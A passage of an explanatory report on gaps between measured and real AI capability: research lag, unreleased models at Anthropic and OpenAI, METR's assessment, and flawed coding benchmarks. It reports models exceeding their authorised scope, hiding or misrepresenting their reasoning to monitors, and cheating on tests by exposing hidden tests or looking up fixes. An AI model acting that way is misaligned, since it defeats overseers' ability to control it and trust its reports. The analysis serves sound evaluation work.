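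Researchers may use older models because the best ones cost too much, because they lack access to them, or because studies take so long to complete and publish. Gringras and Salahshoor consider all of these plausible but don't estimate how much each contributes. They had planned to repeat the analysis with a frontier limited to affordable models, but didn't have the historical prices.

Cost is probably a weak explanation for the lag in many of the smaller studies. Chen and colleagues found that at least a quarter of the studies had sample sizes below 30, and putting a few dozen questions to the best model on sale is usually cheap. Convenience may matter more. *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models* reviewed 30 studies, and in 24 of them the researchers used a model through its official website. A researcher who does this gets whatever model the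 site offers to that account. Only 18 of the 30 studies recorded the version or the access date.

Of the explanations for the lag, only the time research takes has been tested, and only roughly. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months before publication, compared with 3 months for the median preprint. When they looked only at studies of model families still under development, trials were no further behind than other studies. Trials lagged more overall because 62% of them tested a discontinued family, compared with 16% of preprints. They conclude that the lag comes from researchers' choice of model, not from how long the research takes.

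That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A discontinued model may have been the newest available when the trial began, in which case the trial's length caused the lag after all. The comparison within current families also includes only 22 trials. The measure seems to date a family by one of its recent releases, since studies that name GPT-4, Claude or Gemini have a median lag of only one quarter. If so, a trial that spent two years on an early version of GPT-4 could look almost current. A proper test would need the date each team chose its model.

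### What changes when researchers rerun a test

Gringras and Salahshoor stress that a study's conclusion isn't necessarily false just because the model it tested was behind the frontier. A 10-point gap on the ECI might determine whether a model can diagnose a rare disease but not affect whether it can write a clear discharge letter. The index can't show whether a gap matters for a particular task.

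Gringras and Salahshoor tested one version of the suspicion that old models produce false negatives. If old models do, papers that reach negative conclusions should have tested models further behind the frontier than papers that reach positive ones. Overall, there was no clear difference. The estimate was 0.29 points in the opposite direction, with an uncertainty range that includes zero. This counts against the idea that outdated models explain most of the pessimistic findings. It doesn't show that those findings would hold if the studies were rerun with newer models, because researchers with stronger models may also set harder tasks.

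Only rerunning a study can show whether its conclusion still holds. Researchers routinely rerun benchmarks on new models, and the results can change completely, as they did on ARC-AGI-1. Reruns of studies in medicine, law or education seem much rarer, and Gringras and Salahshoor leave them to future work.

A newer version can also do worse. *Same Name, Moving Target* (Zhang, 2026) cites a test in which GPT-4 had to identify prime numbers. The March 2023 version got 84% right and the June version 51%, which is about what guessing would give if half the numbers were prime. Zhang objects that a review of mental health studies pooled results for "GPT-4" although the name covered several versions that behaved differently. In *Authors' Reply*, Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026), who wrote the review, accept that versions differ but point out that treatments in medical reviews are rarely identical either.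 They had grouped the models as closely as the original studies allowed.

Researchers should be able to rerun many more studies on new models, because about three-quarters of those Chen and colleagues reviewed used exam questions or simulated cases, which require no new patients. But half of the papers Ko and colleagues checked didn't give the exact prompt, which makes them harder to rerun. *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis* put the same clinical cases to models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and listed a version identifier for each, which makes it easier for another team to add a newer model.

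## Models that developers do not release

Rerunning an old study with the best publicly available model might still understate what developers' own models can do. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the company used Opus 4.6 internally before releasing it, as it had with its other frontier models. Some gap between developers' models and public ones is therefore routine, but its size is disputed. Developers have confirmed that several unreleased models exist, and outside evaluators have checked some of the developers' claims, but the boldest claims come from anonymous sources.

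### What Anthropic and OpenAI have confirmed

News of Anthropic's Mythos Preview leaked in March 2026, and the company confirmed on 26 March that it had the model. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), published in late April, described a model "so powerful that its maker won't release it to the public", evidently Mythos Preview. AISI ran its own cyber tests on Mythos Preview, so the evidence of the model's hacking skill doesn't come only from Anthropic. The public got a different model, Fable 5, on 9 June.

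In August, Anthropic disclosed a model it calls Model 2. Axios quoted the company's risk report as describing a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks compared with Mythos 5, the other model its staff used heavily. Outsiders cannot convert that description into points on a capability index. Anthropic also had trouble measuring the improvement because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered gains in capability. It said this made it less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports.

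Anthropic also told Axios that it trains many exploratory versions it never intends to release, including Model 2. An unreleased model is therefore not necessarily too dangerous to sell, and it may also be weak. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the unreleased models METR came across at Anthropic this autumn included one from 2022. The newer ones were Model 2, which finished training in July, Model 3 (August to September) and Model 4 (September to October).

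The clearest case of an unreleased OpenAI model is GPT-6.1 Astra. In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Outsiders can't judge from this failure of control how capable the model was. On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as the company's new frontier model. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) treats it as the successor to September's GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-6.1 Astra seems never to have been released publicly.

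### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed staff and saw results from unreleased models, along with data on training and computing.

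METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, METR estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published earlier because METR included newer models that nobody outside Anthropic can use.

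The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate could explain the data from public models alone, but that the internal models rule this out. The evidence is less decisive, since 1.7 lies well inside the interval around 1.9. Still, the unreleased models seem somewhat better than the public trend would predict. METR cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

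Staff estimates were more dramatic. In informal Slack polls, those using the strongest internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave these answers very little weight. People had put little effort into them, and a researcher who writes code 12 times faster still has to wait for experiments to finish.

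### Proofs from unreleased models

Outsiders can judge an unreleased model's mathematical ability without trusting its developer. In September, OpenAI briefed reporters on a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models, according to Fortune (2026). A month later, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the rest could contain errors.

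On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function have real part 1/2. These zeros are closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed.

Alpöge published roughly 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a small program, the kernel, checks every step of a proof. The kernel can only confirm the theorem as written in the file, so someone must also check that it is the intended theorem. The communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, checked both the theorem and the proof within a day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their statement certifying both. They used several independent checkers,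 two of which have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof.

unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) adds that Andrew Sutherland of MIT found no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. The proof also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis for one family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, but not the broader conjectures about other L-functions. On 22 November, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize, still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the listing doesn't count against the proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* calls the machine check as close to a confirmation as anyone can offer for now, since nobody could read the whole argument.

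The proof is much weaker evidence about the gap between public and unreleased models. In his announcement, Alpöge did not specify which Claude he had used, as IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes. Axios later reported that it was an unreleased "research" version. Alpöge also steered the work towards a promising approach, and his collaboration with AI produced over 250,000 pages. The proof therefore shows what one expert, one model and a great deal of computing could do together. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* points out that he left no procedure that a subscriber could repeat with the public Claude. If somebody gave the public Claude the same guidance and as much computing and it failed, that would suggest the unreleased version made the difference.

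### What OpenAI's perplexity figures add

Two days after Alpöge's announcement, OpenAI's chief scientist published an internal measure of its models that includes unreleased work. In his post, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by log-perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities the model gave to each token that actually came next, over N tokens, then

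log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

A lower loss means better predictions. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. OpenAI measures loss on a fixed sample of company code kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, which correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 40% for the correct token.

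The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year. After it upgraded to a model further down the scale, at about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions began arriving one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki expects more new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

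In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) reads the accompanying graph as showing a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap to OpenAI's next internal model. The graph is unusually good evidence that the next model is better at prediction, because the measurements are OpenAI's own and Pachocki admits that publishing them helps competitors.

Perplexity can't show how much more capable the next model will be. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on the perplexity graph, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and is far more capable. Most of that progress came from reasoning and other training that perplexity doesn't capture. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists this among the drawbacks that Pachocki concedes, along with the difficulty of comparing companies that use different data. OpenAI also admits that its held-out sample is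 small. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI progress, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, which thezvi doubts but doesn't rule out.

### The Axios report of November 2026

The main source for the claim that the gap is already very large is Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. It cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies, who called the unreleased models "far more powerful" than the released ones. They said the models had been difficult and sometimes impossible to control in tests, and that some models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it for human monitors. Staff disagree about whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies, and some want to stop training new ones. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a compromise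 under discussion that would let outsiders use such models only through particular products for business, science or mathematics.

Two dozen sources are enough to establish that many people close to these companies are worried, but they are less useful for measuring the gap between unreleased and public models. Sources can be familiar with the debate without having tested the model, and "far more powerful" could mean a few months of progress or several years. Some sources may also have been comparing the internal models with an older public one, because OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra only a week before the article appeared. Mills points to the Riemann proof, OpenAI's mathematics and the Hugging Face attack as visible signs of what unreleased models can do. Those events are real, but none of them is a comparison of an unreleased model with a public one on the same task.

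People who want a slowdown have a reason to describe the models as alarming, and the companies can gain from seeming ahead because investors, customers and recruits prefer the leader. Before his announcement, Alpöge messaged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to check the timing against the company's stock-market debut in November. However, a reputation for models that nobody can control is unlikely to help sales. IBTimes UK notes that Anthropic's shares fell below their initial price in early trading on the day Mills's article came out, though one morning's trading doesn't show why they fell.

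### Estimating the gap from the delay

In the absence of scores, an outsider can make a rough estimate from dates. If a developer holds a model back for D years while the best models gain r points a year, then

gap ≈ D × r.

Anthropic confirmed Mythos Preview on 26 March and released Fable 5 on 9 June, 75 days later. At 15 ECI points a year, progress over that period comes to about 3 points. A rough rule from the index's launch is that 5 points double METR's time horizon, so the withheld model could handle tasks about one and a half times as long as released models could.

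The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Delay | Days | Gap at 15 points a year | Gap at 1.9 times that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview confirmed to Fable 5 released | 75 | 3.1 | 5.9 |
| The same, if training ended 60 days before the confirmation | 135 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra's planned October release to GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 to 47 | 0.7 to 1.9 | 1.3 to 3.7 |

The 60 days are an assumption for illustration. The last column applies METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up. It assumes that the earlier rate was 15 points a year and that other companies sped up equally, but neither is known. The bottom row also assumes that GPT-6.2 Astra is at least as capable as the version OpenAI shelved.

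Even a 3-point difference is hard to detect for a single model. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.99, with an interval almost 7 points wide (151.54 to 158.38). If Epoch AI had scored Mythos Preview and Fable 5 on the same day, it might not have been able to tell them apart.

The dates can also mislead because Fable 5 and Mythos Preview are different models. If Fable 5 was weaker, the public was still behind after 9 June. If it was stronger, the public overtook Mythos Preview that day, but the withheld model's lead had been shrinking before then only if other public models were improving. Anthropic must have finished training Mythos Preview before confirming it, so 75 days probably understates how long people inside the company were ahead.

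The formula has no end date for Model 2 because Anthropic doesn't plan to release the model. Model 2 was about four or five months old at the end of November, but using its age as the delay may overstate it, because Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had come out in the meantime and either may have matched Model 2. The delay should be measured to the release of the first public model of equal ability, and finding that date requires Model 2's scores.

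Progress is also uneven. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led its index for roughly a year from March 2023. Multiplying a one-year delay by 15 points a year would have predicted a large improvement in the best public score over that period, when there was none. When there is a sudden jump, as Mythos seems to have been, the same calculation underestimates the improvement. An average score can also hide a large lead in one field. An unreleased model built for mathematics might be years ahead in proofs but no better than a public model at drafting a contract.

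A typical gap of 3 to 10 points on the ECI seems a reasonable guess, with the lower half more likely when companies are releasing models quickly. That is a few months of progress at recent rates. It is much less than some readings of "far more powerful" imply, but it may still matter, because OpenAI's Slack thread suggests that a modest improvement can let a model produce several proofs where it had repeatedly failed.

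### Why the gap might grow or stay small

Safety delays are the most obvious reason for a growing gap between internal and released models. Both companies told Mills that safety could delay their models, but the effect on the gap depends on which step they delay. Holding back a release, as with GPT-6.1 Astra, widens the gap because the company already has the finished model. Anthropic's delay in pretraining a recent model to improve security did not widen it, because the company's own staff had to wait too.

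A developer may also hold back its best model because it is too expensive to serve to millions of people, particularly if a smaller one is nearly as good. Mynavi News reports that on FrontierCode 2.0, a test of changes to existing code, GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra at about a fifth of the cost per task. OpenAI sells both, but a developer with a still larger model might keep it in-house to generate training data and sell models trained partly on that data. Anthropic uses Model 2 partly to generate data.

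In the long run, the strongest reason not to release a model is that it can help its developer build the next one. This makes it worth more to the company than its sales would suggest, and releasing it gives rivals the same help. METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration came from using AI. If that contribution grows, the rate of progress, r, rises, and the same delay of a few months leaves the public further behind.

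Competition, however, pushes developers to release their best models. Since GPT-4, no model has led Epoch AI's index for much more than three months, which is how long OpenAI's o1 led. A company that withholds its best model for six months will probably see a rival overtake the one it sells. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. By the time its successor arrived in November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had beaten Astra on some coding tests, and Google's lower-priced Gemini 4 Carbon had beaten it on a general index from Artificial Analysis. A withheld model also earns no revenue from customers, and Anthropic now has shareholders who will notice that.

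The pressures can coexist if companies release nearly every model they can make safe and affordable and withhold the rest. The gap would then usually be small and occasionally be large, which fits the record of 2026 fairly well.

### Secret government models

Some people believe that governments have the strongest hidden models and that intelligence agencies are years ahead of AI companies. A loose precedent is public-key encryption, which mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, worked out in the early 1970s. The agency kept the work secret until 1997, and academics discovered the method independently in the meantime.

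But a handful of people could do that work with very little equipment. Building a frontier language model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, a great deal of electricity and hundreds of skilled engineers. Only a few firms make the most advanced chips, and a secret buyer would have to take them from customers who are already competing for them. Builders, power companies and suppliers would know about the data centre. The researchers would have to leave a small field in which companies watch each other's hiring closely.

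At 15 ECI points a year, a government with a two-year lead would be 30 points ahead, more than the 20 that separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5. It would have had to do in secret what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google expect to need two more years to do, and without their revenue. Stealing a company's model would only bring the government level with that company.

None of this disproves the claim, since a well-kept secret would leave no evidence. A state could also direct a company's own staff and data centres, but those same resources produce the company's unreleased models, so a lead of several years would still be hard to explain. More modest versions of the claim are quite plausible. Governments can get early access to a withheld model, as AISI did with Mythos Preview, or get models that refuse less or have been trained further on classified data. When Anthropic published its February report,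 its best model was Opus 4.6, and the government model it listed, Claude Gov, was a version of the less capable Sonnet 4.5. This example covers only one company at one date, but it doesn't suggest that the government was years ahead.

### How outsiders can find out

Anthropic expects to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering every model it runs, including those it uses only internally. A model that finishes training just after one report could therefore be in use for up to six months before the next. At a rate of 15 points a year, that is 7.5 points of progress. The public learned about Models 3 and 4 from METR in November.

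The wording of a public report can conceal capability as much as its timing can. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public August report with the private version that METR read. Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". Its central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said an overall speedup above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

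An outside reviewer can catch signs of hidden capability. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers could not have checked this from the public report alone.

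Readers can't check much of METR's work either. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR secured the right to disclose that redactions had happened, and it described the missing evidence in general terms. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that this makes the work harder to verify, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. He may well be right, but the public still has only one organisation's judgement about one company, and that company invited the review.

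Anthropic has also committed to embedded evaluators, outside staff who would work within the company continuously. They could notice a new model within weeks of its training, while a periodic report might not cover it until later. They would miss anything the company didn't show them and anything at developers that refused to take part. They would also need a large testing budget of their own, because evaluators who test a model poorly will underestimate it, whether or not it has been released.

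Laws could require disclosure from companies that don't volunteer it. In April, Axios reported that the US federal government required no transparency, so the main American duties come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests. Because they cover catastrophic risk as the developer assesses it, a model that was far ahead in mathematics but seemed harmless might barely appear in them.

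New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to follow California's law more closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, but a report would reveal a withheld model only after something had gone wrong.

Most of the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply once a developer places a model on the European market. The Act largely leaves out models that a company uses only for its own research and development, which is how Anthropic describes Model 2. A developer could comply with all three laws without publishing a score for its strongest internal model.

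## When published results overstate what models can do

The gaps described so far make AI systems look weaker than they are, but published results can also overstate their abilities. A score is a lower bound on a model's ability only if the model did the task. If it instead remembered the answer, looked it up or exploited the scorer, its score may be higher than it could get by doing the task.

### Remembered answers and familiar tasks

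A test is contaminated when its answers are in a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified is especially vulnerable to contamination because its 500 problems come from bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. The programmers' original fixes are public online, and many developers train their models on the same projects.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit in which GPT-5 questioned three models about each problem for up to 15 turns to find out what they remembered. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or the problem's exact wording. Gemini 3 Flash did so from a problem's ID alone, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

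OpenAI also caught GPT-5.2 using its memory on a task. A model that can recite an answer might still work the problem out during a test, so this is stronger evidence that memory affects scores. The task's hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the problem description didn't mention, but GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that the project had added this setting in about version 4.1. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If memory explains all of them, it added about 6 percentage points to the score. It may have helped on ordinary tasks too, but OpenAI doesn't estimate by how much.

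Training on tasks that merely resemble the test can also raise a model's score. Kapoor and colleagues point out that developers' reinforcement learning increasingly looks like a set of benchmarks, and that Harbor, a leading test platform, is also a training platform. They give the example of a model that learns always to guess, which raises its score on multiple-choice medical questions but makes it worse at supporting doctors' decisions. The effect of training on similar tasks is hard to measure because there is no leaked answer to search for.

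### Faulty tasks

OpenAI also checked whether the problems in SWE-bench Verified were fair. It had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems.

Most of these faults lower scores. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description left out. One test required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. For example, one description covered a single bug, while the tests covered three.

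The 59.4% applies only to the 138 hard problems, so it comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. If no model could solve those 82 honestly and all the others were sound, the highest score a model could honestly get would be about 84%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the benchmark may have caused some of that apparent slowdown.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Of the 731 public tasks, a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken, and a separate review by engineers found 249. Some of the broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. The first review found this problem in 4.1% of the benchmark, and the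 second found it in 9.4%.

These figures imply that models have passed tasks they shouldn't have been able to pass. By the agents' count, 72.6% of the tasks are sound, but the best score is 80.3%, so the model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 7.7% of the benchmark. Lax tests can explain about 4.1 percentage points of that. The other 3.6 points represent about 26 tasks whose prompts omitted or contradicted a requirement. By the engineers' count, the remainder is about 5 points. The model may have guessed the missing requirement, remembered it or found it somewhere.

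Broken tasks may also help explain why extra tokens raised scores so little on SWE-Bench Pro in AISI's experiment. More tokens rarely help a model guess a function name that appears only in the hidden tests.

### Looking up the answer

Some models have looked up the answers to a coding benchmark. Hyrax (2026), a vendor's blog, relays an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Cursor found that in 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-Bench Pro, the model had retrieved the fix from the project's version history or the web. When Cursor blocked both sources, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model fell by a similar amount. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already removed the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions this way.

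Retrieved fixes accounted for 63% of the original score, or about 55 of its 87 points, but blocking retrieval lowered the score by only 14 points. Opus 4.8 could apparently solve about three-quarters of the tasks behind those 55 points without looking up the fix, although memory and lax tests may have helped with some of them.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

Cheating caused a much larger problem when METR (2026) measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's trial submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

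To calculate a time horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which it crosses 50%. How it scored the cheating runs changed the result enormously:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | What the treatment assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Sol couldn't have done these tasks honestly |
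| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Sol's honest runs are typical of the rest |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – | Sol could have done all these tasks honestly |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. To see how scoring can matter so much, suppose a model makes 20 attempts at long tasks, with 4 honest successes, 6 honest failures and 10 cases of cheating. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the evaluator leaves those runs out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Only the last figure is above the 50% threshold, so the scoring rule decides whether tasks of that length are within the model's horizon.

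METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. Counting cheating as failure probably makes the horizon too short, because a model may cheat on a task it could have done honestly, as Opus 4.8 seems to have done on SWE-Bench Pro. But the horizon could still be too long if METR missed some of the cheating. Excluding the runs with cheating removed all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative for a model at this level. Counting those runs as successes gives Sol credit for work it didn't do and produces a figure far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. METR adds that prompt wording can affect how often a model cheats, so slightly different instructions might have produced different numbers for the same model.

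METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but it relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

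Of the three figures, 11.3 hours is the best estimate of what Sol did within the rules. To find out what Sol could do if it couldn't cheat, METR would need new runs with the loopholes closed, as in Cursor's experiment.

### Choosing which successes to publish

A result can be genuine and still mislead if its developer leaves out the failures. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one objection to using conference acceptances as evidence that AI can do research. A developer can submit many machine-written papers, announce the ones that get in and never mention the rest. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, 20 submissions give an 88% chance of at least one success. Luck also plays a large part in peer review. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the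 accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

Some developers report their failures. AI Scientist-v2's developers disclosed that one of the three papers they submitted to a workshop scored above the acceptance threshold. Others report less consistently. OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that the company left this out of Sol's 81-page system card.

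Demonstrations can also overstate what models can do. Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build an iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. It needed avoidable help once, when it forgot where some login details were. A single success like this, or even the best of fifty attempts, is good evidence that something is possible, but it shouldn't be presented as typical. A person who picks the approach and discards the bad attempts also supplies some of the ability.

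### Two research projects that failed

Benchmarks may also overstate what models can do because real work is less tidy than benchmark tasks. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers and had researchers who wrote those papers grade the results. One question was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that new data differ from the data a model was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each for six days in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness, with $3,000 for tokens and separate funds for computing.

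The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments, repairing crashed machines and producing complete papers. Nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started with sensible ideas and dropped them after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. The other tried a few methods, then made what the author grading it called "a huge leap" by arguing that no method could work.

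Better elicitation would probably have improved the papers somewhat. Trial runs with reasoning switched off had gone much worse, so the settings mattered. A bug in OpenClaw forced 14 restarts in one project and 5 in the other, and the agent lost some of what it had learned each time. Each agent also spent less than half of its token budget. The harness required the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, but another copy of the model could waive this rule, so an obvious next step is to try a harness that enforces it.

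There is also good evidence that the agents failed because they kept working on bad ideas, which more money wouldn't fix. The researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex harness, which made the agent continue whenever it stopped early. Sol spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes. In the main runs, AI reviewers had repeatedly pointed out the central weaknesses, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again.

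The study has only two questions, and its graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of its leaders also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The scores were too low for modest bias to explain, but newer models have since overtaken the ones tested. The team also couldn't test Anthropic's best model, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research. The results are therefore good evidence that engineering scores from mid-2026 overstated research ability, but weaker evidence about what the best agents can do now.

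### Beginners in a biology laboratory

A high score can also overstate how much a model helps people. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models this good would help beginners in a real laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, without their usual safety filters. Participants had eight weeks to work through tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus.

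Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on most of the individual tasks. For example, 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, although this difference could be due to chance. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

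There were so few successes that the main comparison is largely inconclusive. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, at 7.8%. Active Site, which ran the trial, describes the results in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* as showing a positive trend that was not statistically significant. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

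Better models or better use of them might have changed the result. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), notes that such a trial measures the model's ability and the user's skill together, so it may understate what the model makes possible. Four in ten participants in the AI group never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. But participants who used the models more heavily were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so more use alone might not have helped.

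The models' own mistakes probably mattered more. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA, which needs only a computer, and then assemble them. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but many had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. Only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their final attempts. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate at the laboratory bench may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), not the 21% (12 of 56) that the original count implies.

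Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. If all 60 had started with the right pieces and method and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have finished this task instead of 12. This estimate is optimistic because those who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory, and the 25 would still have had to complete the other core tasks. But it suggests that repeating the trial with current models could show a larger benefit. Hong and colleagues warn against using their trial as a worst-case estimate.

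### When a score is both too high and too low

A model's capability is the best score it can reach within a given budget. Its reliability is how often it succeeds on an ordinary attempt, and its usefulness is how much better people do with it than without it. The same score can overstate a model's reliability and understate its capability.

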